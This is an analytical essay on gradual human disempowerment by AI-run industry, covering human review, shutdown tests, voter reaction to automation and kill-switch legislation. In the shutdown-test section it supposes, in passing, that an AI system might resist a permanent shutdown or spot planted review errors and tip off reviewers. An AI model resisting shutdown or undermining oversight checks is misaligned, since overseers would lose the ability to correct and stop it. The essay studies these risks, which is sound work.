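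Independent tests can show whether AI still needs people for particular kinds of work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. With thousands of dollars of computing, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. This is good evidence that people were still contributing something essential in the fall of 2026, but it covers only one technique, and such tests quickly become outdated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update from the evaluation group METR, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

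The need for people could also disappear faster than it seems from the share of projects they work on. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. Suppose a project has five tasks, and an agent has the same independent chance of finishing each.

| Tasks finished without help | Five-task projects that need a person |
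|---|---|
| 46% | 98% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 98% | 10% |

When agents' share of tasks rises from 46% to 70%, people still work on most projects, and a manager might see little change. A rise from 70% to 98% removes people from most projects. A count of projects or code changes that need a person would therefore drop most clearly late in the shift, so it would be better to track individual tasks as well.

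### Whether human review changes anything

A person can take part in every decision without affecting any of them, so it matters how often reviewers overrule the machine. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) gives a small example from Google. The model worked unattended for 11 hours to speed up a large program with nearly 17,000 automated tests. Human reviewers then decided what went into the product, accepting two of its changes and rejecting four. The accepted changes cut the preparation time for long sessions by about 40%.

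A high rejection rate shows that reviewers are paying attention, but a low one could mean either that they have stopped or that the AI now makes few mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 changes, 20 of them bad. Attentive reviewers might reject 18 of the bad changes, and inattentive reviewers 2. If the system improves until only 2 in 1,000 changes are bad, attentive reviewers will also reject about 2, so their rejection rate will look the same as that of the inattentive reviewers before the improvement.

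Companies could distinguish attentive reviewers from inattentive ones by planting errors. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to check that screeners are watching. If a company added 50 bad changes to the review queue, attentive reviewers would catch about 45 and inattentive ones about 5, however good the AI had become. The planted errors would need to be as subtle as real ones, and an AI system that could recognize them might warn the reviewers or do the checking for them.

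Reviewers may also run out of time. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google Cloud's technology office, writes that AI has moved the bottleneck in software from writing code to reviewing it. A reviewer with six hours a day can spend an hour on each of six changes. If AI raises the number to 60 changes a day, each gets six minutes. The company could still truthfully report that a person had reviewed 100% of its code, so it would be worth publishing the minutes per decision alongside the percentage.

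### Testing a shutdown

People could review every decision carefully and still be unable to stop an industry they depended on. The most direct way to test whether they can stop it is to switch part of it off. Stock markets offer a modest precedent, since computers place most of the orders and exchanges must halt trading for 15 minutes when prices fall far enough. This happened on American exchanges on four days in March 2020, and trading stopped and resumed as planned.

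A 15-minute halt in share trading is easy because nobody needs to trade shares to survive. Suppose AI systems run a city's food deliveries, the shops hold three days of groceries, and human dispatchers would need ten days to take over. The off switch may work perfectly, but if people left the system off, the shops would run out of food before the dispatchers were ready. The useful measurement is the gap between how long people can manage without the system and how long they need to replace it. In this city the gap is seven days, and officials could close it by storing more food or keeping more dispatchers in practice. If the gap grew every year, people would be losing control even as deliveries became faster and cheaper.

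Shutdown tests are expensive, so companies would tend to avoid them. A plant that closes for one day loses about 0.3% of its annual output, and a rival that skipped the test would avoid that loss. Under the competitive pressure that Critch describes, voluntary tests would probably become shorter and rarer until governments required them. Companies could also make a test easier to pass by picking an unimportant plant, preparing for weeks, or quietly moving the work to another site. An AI system might cooperate with a test it expected to end in an hour but resist a permanent shutdown.

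A successful test shows only that the person who gave the order could stop that system on that day. If only a chief executive has the authority to give that order, the public may have no more control than before. The result would also go out of date quickly. In an economy growing by 30% a year, more than half of all production would have been added since a test three years earlier.

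## Public reaction: whether economic decline becomes a political issue

Governments are unlikely to require shutdown tests, or any other costly check on AI-run industry, unless voters want them. The third premise of the visibility reply is that voters will want them, because people notice and object when wages, jobs, prices or inequality get worse. Whether people object seems to depend on how they experience the loss. They have rioted over losses that nobody had yet measured, but have also lived for decades with declines that appear only in national statistics.

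### A decline that few people felt

Labor's share of output in American business has fallen by about 11 percentage points since early 2000. If it had stayed at its old level and businesses had produced just as much, average pay would now be about 21% higher. This large loss built up over 26 years, so for someone earning $60,000 it amounts to missing a raise of about $440 in a typical year, and payslips don't show missed raises.

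*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) reports that American productivity grew by 64.9% between 1979 and 2013, while hourly pay for 80% of the workforce grew by only 8.2%. It also finds that labor's share of income in the United States after 1980 followed nearly the same path as in Britain after 1780. Only the British workers smashed machines, so a falling share alone can't explain a revolt. Americans could also vote, unlike most British workers.

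People are bad at judging inequality too. In *Misperceiving Inequality* (2018), the economist Vladimir Gimpelson and the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined large surveys from many countries. In one, people saw five diagrams of a society, ranging from a tiny elite above a mass of poor people to a society with most people near the top, and were asked to pick the one most like their own country. About 29% chose correctly, when guessing would have given 20%. People also had little idea whether inequality was rising or where they stood themselves. Their support for redistribution correlated with how unequal they thought their country was, and had little to do with how unequal it really was.

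A skeptic can reply that these surveys cover ordinary differences between countries, and that the extreme inequality in Trammell and Patel's forecast would be much harder to misjudge because most people would have lost their wages. Inequality has also become a political issue before, as in 2011, when Occupy Wall Street protesters adopted the slogan "We are the 99%". But those protests came a decade after labor's share of income began its steepest decline, and it took a financial crisis to prompt them.

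### Riots before anyone had the statistics

Workers reacted more violently in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12%. From 1800 to 1830 pay didn't grow. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, and profits' share more than doubled. Friedrich Engels described the workers' misery in 1845, at about the time it began to ease. Between 1840 and 1900 the real wage rose by 123%, faster than output per worker.

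Historians dispute these numbers. Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster than Allen's sources suggest and that output grew more slowly. Nicholas Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than what a worker's pay could buy, but finds that labor's share of income changed little. Crafts's two findings can both be true if the things workers bought became more expensive relative to the things they made. Suppose a weaver's output doubles, the price of cloth halves, and the price of bread stays the same. The mill's revenue is unchanged, so it can pay the weaver the same share of it as before, but the weaver can buy no more bread despite making twice as much cloth. If Crafts is right, labor's share alone would not have shown that workers' purchasing power was falling behind their output.

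People who rioted against machines in eighteenth-century Britain acted on what was happening to their own trades. Nobody had national averages of wages and output per worker at the time, and economic historians worked them out only long afterward. Frey and colleagues describe how sawyers burned down a mechanized sawmill at Limehouse in London in 1768, and how rioters in Lancashire attacked machines in 1779. By Allen's estimates, the average real wage was then growing slightly faster than output per worker, so a minister who saw the national figures would have had no reason to expect trouble.

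The Luddites broke textile machines between 1811 and 1813, and the government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. As power looms spread, the earnings of handloom weavers eventually fell to bare subsistence, but an average across all trades largely hides this. Farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots of the 1830s, and unrest was about 50% more likely in places that had adopted the machines.

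A national political movement took longer to form. The Chartists, who campaigned for votes for all men and other reforms of Parliament, published their demands in 1838, nearly forty years after average pay had, by Allen's account, stopped growing. More than three million people signed their 1842 petition. They wanted a say in how the country was governed, whereas the Luddites had mostly wanted to protect their trades.

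These cases support the premise that people object when they lose their livelihoods, but they give less support to the idea that economic statistics would prompt the objection. Crowds protested a loss that fell on one trade in one county, even though the average looked fine, and perhaps nobody would have protested if the loss had been spread thinly over everyone.

### How voters responded to Chinese imports

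Modern voters can object more easily, and economists have measured how they voted when imports cost them jobs. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. *Importing Political Polarization* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compares American local labor markets whose industries faced different amounts of this competition. Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, so the study isolates the increase that came from China's growing ability to export.

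Autor and colleagues compare a district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Between 2002 and 2016, the more exposed district became 13.2 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican to the House of Representatives. Between 2000 and 2008, more exposed counties shifted about 0.9 points further toward the Republican presidential candidate, and the difference lasted through 2016. Both estimates are only marginally significant, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive.

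Voters didn't agree on a remedy. In counties where non-Hispanic white people were less than half of the voting-age population, exposure to imports made a liberal Democrat 21.5 percentage points more likely to win. Moderate Democrats lost out both there and in other counties. Since this economic pain pushed people in opposite directions, economic pain may not produce a united demand for human control.

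The response was also slow. Imports surged after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but exposed districts became clearly more likely to elect Republicans only from 2010 on. Broad tariffs on Chinese goods came in 2018, 17 years after the surge began. If AI-run industry grew by 30% a year, it would be about ten times as large after nine years and more than 80 times as large after 17, so voters would need to respond faster than they did to Chinese imports. They might do so, because the change would also be faster.

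### How voters responded to robots

Frey and colleagues estimated how industrial robots affected voting in the 2016 US presidential election. They measured each local labor market's exposure to robots using its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry added nationwide between 2011 and 2015. An area could have attracted robots for reasons that also affected its politics, so they repeated the analysis using each area's mix of industries in 1980. In their preferred estimate, one more robot per thousand workers raised Donald Trump's share of the vote, relative to Mitt Romney's in 2012, by 1.3 percentage points.

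They calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the election, if the growth in robots had been 95% smaller. This is very uncertain, because Clinton needed Pennsylvania and wins it in the calculation by only 0.01% of the vote, or roughly 600 ballots. The election was also close enough that many other things could have decided it. Autor and colleagues, for example, estimate that halving the growth in Chinese imports would have flipped the same three states.

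Trump barely mentioned technology in the campaign. He promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of which had been lost to machines. In a 2014 survey of working-age Americans without jobs, 35% said technology was a reason they weren't working, slightly more than the 32% who mentioned jobs going overseas. But voters can only choose among the candidates they have, and none was campaigning against automation. People can therefore notice an economic loss, object to it and still end up supporting a policy aimed at something else.

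*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Someone's current job is a poor guide to how much robots have affected them, because a welder who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a taxi. The study therefore estimated each person's exposure from the job they would probably have had before automation, how easily robots can do that job, and how fast the country was adopting robots. According to the researchers' university, Bocconi, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, while average support for these parties was only about 5%.

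| Study | Who is compared | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | US counties with high and low exposure to Chinese imports | 0.9 points for the Republican presidential candidate, 2000–2008 |
| Frey and colleagues | US counties with high and low exposure to robots | 0.9 points for Trump in 2016 |
| Anelli and colleagues | Individuals in western Europe with high and low exposure to robots | 3.5 points for the radical right |

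The European estimate may be larger partly because it follows individuals. Anelli and colleagues find that economic distress and political dissatisfaction are clear in data on individuals but disappear in regional averages, because automation helps some people and hurts others in the same town.

Economic loss can also make people give up on politics. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence it. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), summarizing the European evidence, finds that radical-right parties mainly attract people who fear losing status, while people already in hardship become more apathetic. If that holds for AI, public opposition could peak when people expect to lose their jobs, then weaken after they lose them. But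 many supporters of the Chartists were already very poor, which is a reason to doubt this pattern.

### AI in American politics in 2026

Americans began to treat AI as a political issue in 2026, while unemployment was still near 4%. On July 13, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel Prize winners, released a statement saying that institutions "must act now", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could displace workers on a large scale, though it could also greatly improve living standards. Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed the statement.

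The signatories were responding to a forecast. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab organized the statement, and payroll research by its economists had found trouble among young workers in jobs exposed to AI but no widespread job loss. Labor economists were prepared to call for action before the national figures changed.

Many workers also resisted AI without waiting for wage and employment figures. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a June survey of 1,005 employed Americans by the company Software Finder. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% said they were holding back because they feared becoming replaceable. At the end of May, Apollo's Torsten Slok had published a note saying there was no evidence of job losses from AI. He didn't report slower wage growth in exposed jobs until the end of July.

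Smaller paychecks can't explain most of the revolt, contrary to Lichtenberg's suggestion, because half of the people in the survey were resisting and the jobs in Slok's exposed group employ less than 4% of the workforce. Some resistance may have little to do with fear, since a worker who thinks a tool is useless has an ordinary reason not to use it. Only 16% of those surveyed thought their company was adopting AI because it was really useful to the business.

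The wider public was also worried. In October, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In the midterm campaigns, candidates from both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale.

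The news site Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, that groups favoring AI safety did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Politicians may respond to an issue before it decides many elections, especially if they expect it to decide the next ones.

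### Fear that arrives before the statistics

This evidence supports the visibility reply in one way. The China shock took nine years to change who won seats in Congress, whereas AI was a campaign issue four years after ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone had lost a job to it. People can evidently object to something before it happens. If they keep doing so, it matters less that wages and unemployment might change too late.

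But according to the reply, economic damage would alert people, and in 2026 something else did, most likely news coverage, layoffs that companies blamed on AI, and monthly bills. A layoff of 5,000 people at a famous company can lead the evening news even though it is a small fraction of a normal month's job losses, while 5,000 fewer hires spread across 10,000 firms probably won't. Nobody has shown how much each of these contributed. One clue is that most adults in the October poll still thought AI was developing too fast, even though announced layoffs attributed to AI had fallen by 97% since May, but a single poll can't show whether the worry had begun to fade.

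Alarm that depends on news can also stop when the news changes. Suppose politicians warn of mass unemployment in 2026, 2028 and 2030, and unemployment is 4% each time. By 2030 a candidate who wants to leave AI companies alone could cite the unemployment rate as proof that the warnings were wrong. If AI systems had meanwhile taken over most business decisions, the unemployment rate would have given no sign of it, and people would have had a good reason to ignore anyone who raised the alarm.

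### What people ask for

Suppose people do notice and object. Their demands still differ in whether money could settle them.

| Demand | Example | Would a payment satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Replace lost wages or share AI companies' profits | Yes, if it is large enough and keeps coming |
| Prices | Stop data centers from raising household electricity bills | Yes, as long as people can still buy what they need |
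| Jobs | Limit how many workers a company can replace with machines | Only for people who worked mainly for the money |
| Control | Let citizens decide how companies develop and use AI | No |

Lost income and higher prices are the easiest harms to compensate. A public fund can send checks, and an AI company can cover the increase in a town's electricity bills, as some have promised to do. Colantone, who worked on the European study, is hopeful about compensation for automation in particular. Imports from China ruined whole industrial districts, but firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so there are profits nearby to redistribute.

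Many people want more than compensation. In a 2017 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 58% of Americans said there should be limits on the number of jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. Such limits could protect human control by accident. If the law required that people run part of every power station, the industry would still need those workers, and they could refuse to work.

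The Economic Policy Institute argues that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining power. This could address either jobs or control, since a union can use that power to win higher pay or to decide how a company uses AI. The economists' July statement goes further toward control by calling for institutions that can steer AI. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who signed it, separately called for collective, democratic choices rather than leaving the outcome to markets.

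Voters may also want somebody to take their side, whether or not it improves anything. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 raised the average American duty on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21.0%. *Help for the Heartland* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) finds that they had produced no measurable gain in jobs or earnings by 2023 in areas whose industries they protected. Yet voters there moved toward Trump in 2020 and 2024, especially in places that Chinese imports had hurt earlier. Residents didn't report that their incomes had improved, so they probably weren't mistaken about the tariffs' results. They seem to have rewarded Trump for confronting China.

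Payments to farmers did less for the Republicans. Farmers received more than $23 billion from the government to make up for other countries' retaliatory tariffs. The money supported jobs in farming areas, but Autor and colleagues find almost no effect on whether people there identified as Republicans, though the estimate is imprecise. Similarly, a politician might win more votes by denouncing AI companies than by sending out checks, even if the companies changed nothing.

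Most protests mix these demands, which makes them easier to buy off. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters in a town oppose a data center, 35 because of their electricity bills and 25 because they think AI companies are becoming too powerful. The company offers to pay any increase in the bills. This satisfies the 35, so opposition drops to 25 and the town approves the project. The voters who were worried about power get no concessions and no longer have the majority they needed to stop the project.

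## Whether a political response would restore control

If the town's voters had held out and stopped the data center, the company could have built it in the next town, and its other data centers would have kept running. A successful protest is therefore not nearly enough to satisfy the fourth premise of the visibility reply. Public anger has to lead to measures that let people direct or stop AI-run industry again, and those measures have to work before it is too late.

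### Why a few governments might be enough

The AI risk researcher Carl Shulman made perhaps the best case that governments would succeed, in a 2021 exchange with Critch about the Production Web. In Critch's scenario, company boards never agree to slow down. Shulman answered that governments can overrule them and that only a few governments matter. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced more than $54 trillion a year, and AI and computing were even more concentrated than the economy. Powerful states regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than the threat of human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

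Shulman assumes that leaders will have AI advisers that are at least honest enough not to lie blatantly about a coming catastrophe. Leaders who heard such a warning would have selfish reasons to act, and the advisers could help them stop any company that tried to overthrow the government. A handful of powers could then agree to slow down. They could accept less growth because they would still be ahead of everyone else. Shulman acknowledges that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers.

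In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people have to prepare for a coup or a sudden takeover now, but that researchers can leave most of the work on a gradual loss of control until later. People could study a gradual loss as it unfolded, and by then researchers could set millions of AI systems to work on it.

Davidson also expects rival countries to cooperate, because they would face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year if both restrain their AI-run firms. A country that cheats gains 5 in the first year, but then the other stops cooperating and each gains only 1 a year. Over five years, the cheating country gains 9 in total, compared with 15 if both had kept cooperating. A country would gain by cheating only if the other couldn't detect it, or if a short lead were enough to win permanently.

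These arguments make a stronger case that leaders would keep control than that voters would. In Shulman's argument, leaders act to save their own lives. If AI-run industry left a small elite comfortable and in charge, everyone else would have lost control even if the elite's advisers were perfectly honest.

### Steps too small to trigger a response

Critch replied that leaders might never act, because each step could look harmless. He imagines two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In the first, a faction comes to care more about efficient business than about those values. The shift makes the first culture more productive, but it is too subtle to make the leaders of both cultures meet and regulate it. By the time the second culture feels threatened, the first can no longer rein in its faction, so the second lets a similar faction grow.

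Governments can miss a loss of control that happens in small steps if they compare each year only with the one before. Suppose the share of major business decisions that people could still reverse falls by 4% a year. A government that reacts only to an annual fall of 10% would never react, even though the share would drop to 44% of its original level after 20 years. A government that compared each year with the starting point would see a fall of more than 10% by year 3. An honest adviser could easily make that comparison if somebody collected the figures.

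Regulators sometimes act on harms that nobody can feel. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, gives the example of lead in food. Nobody would notice the amount in one meal, but small doses can slowly damage people's mental health, and food regulation now prevents this. But governments responded slowly to climate change even though they knew about it for decades. Shulman expects leaders to treat AI more like nuclear war than like climate change, because their own lives would be in danger. That comparison fits the end of Critch's story but not the beginning, when goods are cheap and nobody is dying.

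An adviser also can't make a leader listen. One reader of "Gradual Disempowerment" suggested that an AI system built to satisfy people's preferences won't give them wisdom they lack. A president who cared only about keeping a boom going until the next election might get excellent AI help in doing so.

Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance that, this century, two or more cultures would keep giving up control of their technology until humanity died out. He said his estimate had fallen over the previous three years, partly because governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

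### Countries that regulate and fall behind

In a later version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, governments do notice. They make automated companies report what they spend money on and how that spending will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow them or "fall behind in significance".

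Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One regulates its AI-run firms and grows by 10% a year, while the other grows by 30%. After ten years the regulating country's economy is 2.6 times its original size, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to 16%. Its citizens and generals can see how much richer the other country has become and how much more it could spend on weapons.

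*The AI Risk Spectrum* includes a scenario in which countries sign several agreements to limit automation, but the agreements fail because any country that cheats can capture the others' markets. Davidson expects only a few countries and companies to lead, which would help. But Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that limiting the use of AI would be much harder than pausing its development. Only a few companies build the leading models, while almost every company has a reason to use them. Governments could focus the limits on suppliers of models and chips, but this would work only if firms couldn't get them elsewhere.

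Davidson, in trying to argue the other side, raises a problem with checking that countries keep their promises. To trust another country's AI, an inspector would have to examine the AI's code and all its training data. If the inspector were also an AI, the other country might refuse, fearing that it would send secrets home. The other country could rule this out only by examining the inspector in the same way. Cheating would then be hard to detect, and countries would no longer benefit from restraint.

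In September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The government refused, arguing that blocking a model in Britain alone would do little if it remained available elsewhere or if others developed it abroad (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This argument is reasonable for a country that hosts few of the leading AI companies, but the United States could not use it so easily.

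### Companies that people depend on

In Critch's story, a shutdown would mean civil war, which even a government strong enough to act alone might fear. In Critch and Russell's 2023 version, even a successful shutdown would bring decades of economic disruption, and possibly famine. They compare humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and have to spend their lives protecting the trees.

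Dependence would also make smaller orders harder to enforce. A company obeys safety rules partly because the government could close it. If closing it would cut off a third of the country's food, the company could break the rules and expect nothing worse than a fine.

Kulveit and colleagues think companies would gain influence over governments well before that. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to shape laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws then make them richer. If AI companies kept spending 0.1% of their revenue on politics while that revenue grew from $100 billion to $10 trillion, their political budget would grow from $100 million to $10 billion.

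Critch and Russell point to the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and then struggled to regulate because the companies interfered. But many governments eventually restricted tobacco, and the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the 2026 midterms. Money clearly helps a company delay regulation, but it is less clear that it can prevent regulation indefinitely while elections still matter.

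### Strikes by people nobody needs

Workers have often won concessions by refusing to work. Suppose a port earns $5 million a day and has 1,000 dockworkers. If they all strike, the port closes and loses $5,000 a day per striker. Automation then replaces everyone except 100 people who repair the cranes. A strike by the repairers would still close the port, so each of them could cost it $50,000 a day. Then machines become able to do the repairs, for $100,000 a day more than the repairers earn. A strike would now cost the port only $1,000 a day per striker, and nothing once machine repairs are as cheap as human ones.

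Each remaining worker's bargaining power therefore rises tenfold before it collapses. The repairers could use that power to demand a permanent say in how the port operates or a large raise. The raise is more tempting, but it would be worth little once the machines arrived. The 900 workers who had already left could not threaten to strike.

Customers would lose leverage too. In the earlier example of rising consumption, people use only 9% of what the economy produces by year 9. A boycott by every person on Earth would directly affect no more than that share, and it couldn't include food for long.

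People who lose their jobs can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This seems right for the next few elections. After that, voters' ability to regulate AI depends on whether officials can enforce what voters choose, and whether they still want to once the state no longer relies on citizens' taxes or work.

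### Which objections assume misaligned AI

Shulman and Davidson both agree that much of the danger is real if AI is misaligned. Davidson accepts that competition would then push people to rely on untrustworthy systems, and that human wealth, official powers and AI advisers would offer much less protection. Some objections to their optimism therefore matter only if developers fail to align AI, but most would matter even if they succeed.

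| Objection | Does it assume misaligned AI? |
|---|---|
| Each step is too small to trigger a response | Not necessarily, but honest advisers make it less likely |
| Countries that regulate fall behind | No, because obedient AI would also make a lightly regulated economy grow faster |
| Firms fight a shutdown | Yes, unless their human owners order them to |
| People depend on the firms for basic needs | No |
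| Companies use their wealth to shape policy | No, because human owners already do this |
| Strikes stop working | No |

Davidson, who doesn't count rule by a few people as the disempowerment of humanity, thinks it is about ten times less likely that all humans lose power despite aligned AI than that power becomes extremely concentrated or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. But according to the visibility reply, public anger will restore control, and most voters won't regain control if they are ignored, whether by a machine or by a billionaire.

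The disagreement also depends on what "aligned" means. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud argues that people could lose control even if every AI system does exactly what it's told. Kulveit, replying to Davidson, says the danger doesn't require misalignment if "aligned" means broadly doing what the developer wants. He agrees that it does if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

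Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which grew out of a body that collected customs for medieval kings. It still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. AI systems loyal to a government as an institution could treat elected officials much the same way. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. They probably could at first, but a minister who gets good results from a system has little reason to change it.

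### How early the warning has to come

A political response takes time. After a signal appears, people have to recognize what it means, legislators have to pass a law, and the law has to change what companies do. All of this has to happen while people can still redirect the companies, so

time to spare = (end of window − date of signal) − (recognition + law + effect)

Suppose companies start handing decisions to AI in year 0 and nobody can redirect the companies after year 10. Suppose also that recognizing the problem, passing a law and putting it into effect take two years each.

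| Signal | Appears | Law works by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Year 2 | Year 8 | Two years to spare |
| Late | Year 7 | Year 13 | Three years too late |
| None | Never | Never | No response to economic data |

Falling wages could be an early signal of a loss of control if they fell while industry still needed people for essential work. The signal could come late if wages collapsed only once machines could do the last of that work. There might be no signal if pay held up, or if dividends and public payments replaced it.

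Two years per stage is optimistic by past standards. Broad tariffs on Chinese goods came 17 years after imports surged, and at that pace even a response to a signal in year 0 would come seven years too late. If AI companies kept growing at 30% a year, their industry would also become almost five times as large during a six-year response, so a law designed for its original size might be far too weak.

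AI could speed up the response, as Davidson hopes. If it cut recognition and lawmaking to six months each, a law responding to the late signal would start working in year 10, just as the window closed. But AI could also speed up the industry. If the industry developed twice as fast, the early signal would appear in year 1 and the window would close in year 5. The original six-year response would then be too late even if it began at the early signal. The faster three-year response would be in time if it began at the early signal, but not if it began at the late one.

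Legislators could save more time by passing the law before any signal appears. If the law already let regulators redirect companies once some measure crossed a threshold, and officials needed six months to confirm the crossing, even the late signal in year 7 would leave half a year to spare. Davidson may be right that researchers will understand the problem better later, but that is a weak reason for governments to delay creating powers they might need. If no signal ever appeared in wages or jobs, the law would need a different trigger, such as a failed shutdown test.

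### Paying people or keeping the power to stop companies

A law can calm the public without giving anyone more control. In September 2026, the US House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). The bill would make AI data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, which is fair to households but would give nobody a new way to decide what happens inside the data centers.

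Other bills try to preserve the power to stop AI. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies. That is real control, but a gradual loss of power might never produce an emergency, because every model could be working as intended when companies stopped needing anyone's approval.

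Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centers. The moratorium would address gradual growth more directly by keeping the industry at a size people can still manage, but it would not help them redirect existing data centers.

National legislators propose regulating or restricting AI far more often than compensating workers. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, classified the proposals about AI and work in about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They found that 2.3% of the proposals were for compensation and 21.8% were for regulation or restriction. This is some evidence against the fear that governments will just pay people instead of restricting AI. But the regulation or restriction category includes measures such as robot taxes and limits on workplace surveillance,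 which would not let anyone stop a company.

Most proposals (55.2%) were for investing in AI and helping companies adopt it. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to propose this, as one would expect if countries fear falling behind. Radical-right parties, which gain support from workers exposed to robots, also mostly favored adoption. Angry workers who vote against the establishment could therefore help elect a party that wants to speed up AI adoption.

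Even a law that grants the right power may not work when officials need it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. If the company refused to cooperate, the government would probably have to go to court. It would also have to find the computers running the system, and cutting them off from the grid might not be enough, because data centers in two recent incidents lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.
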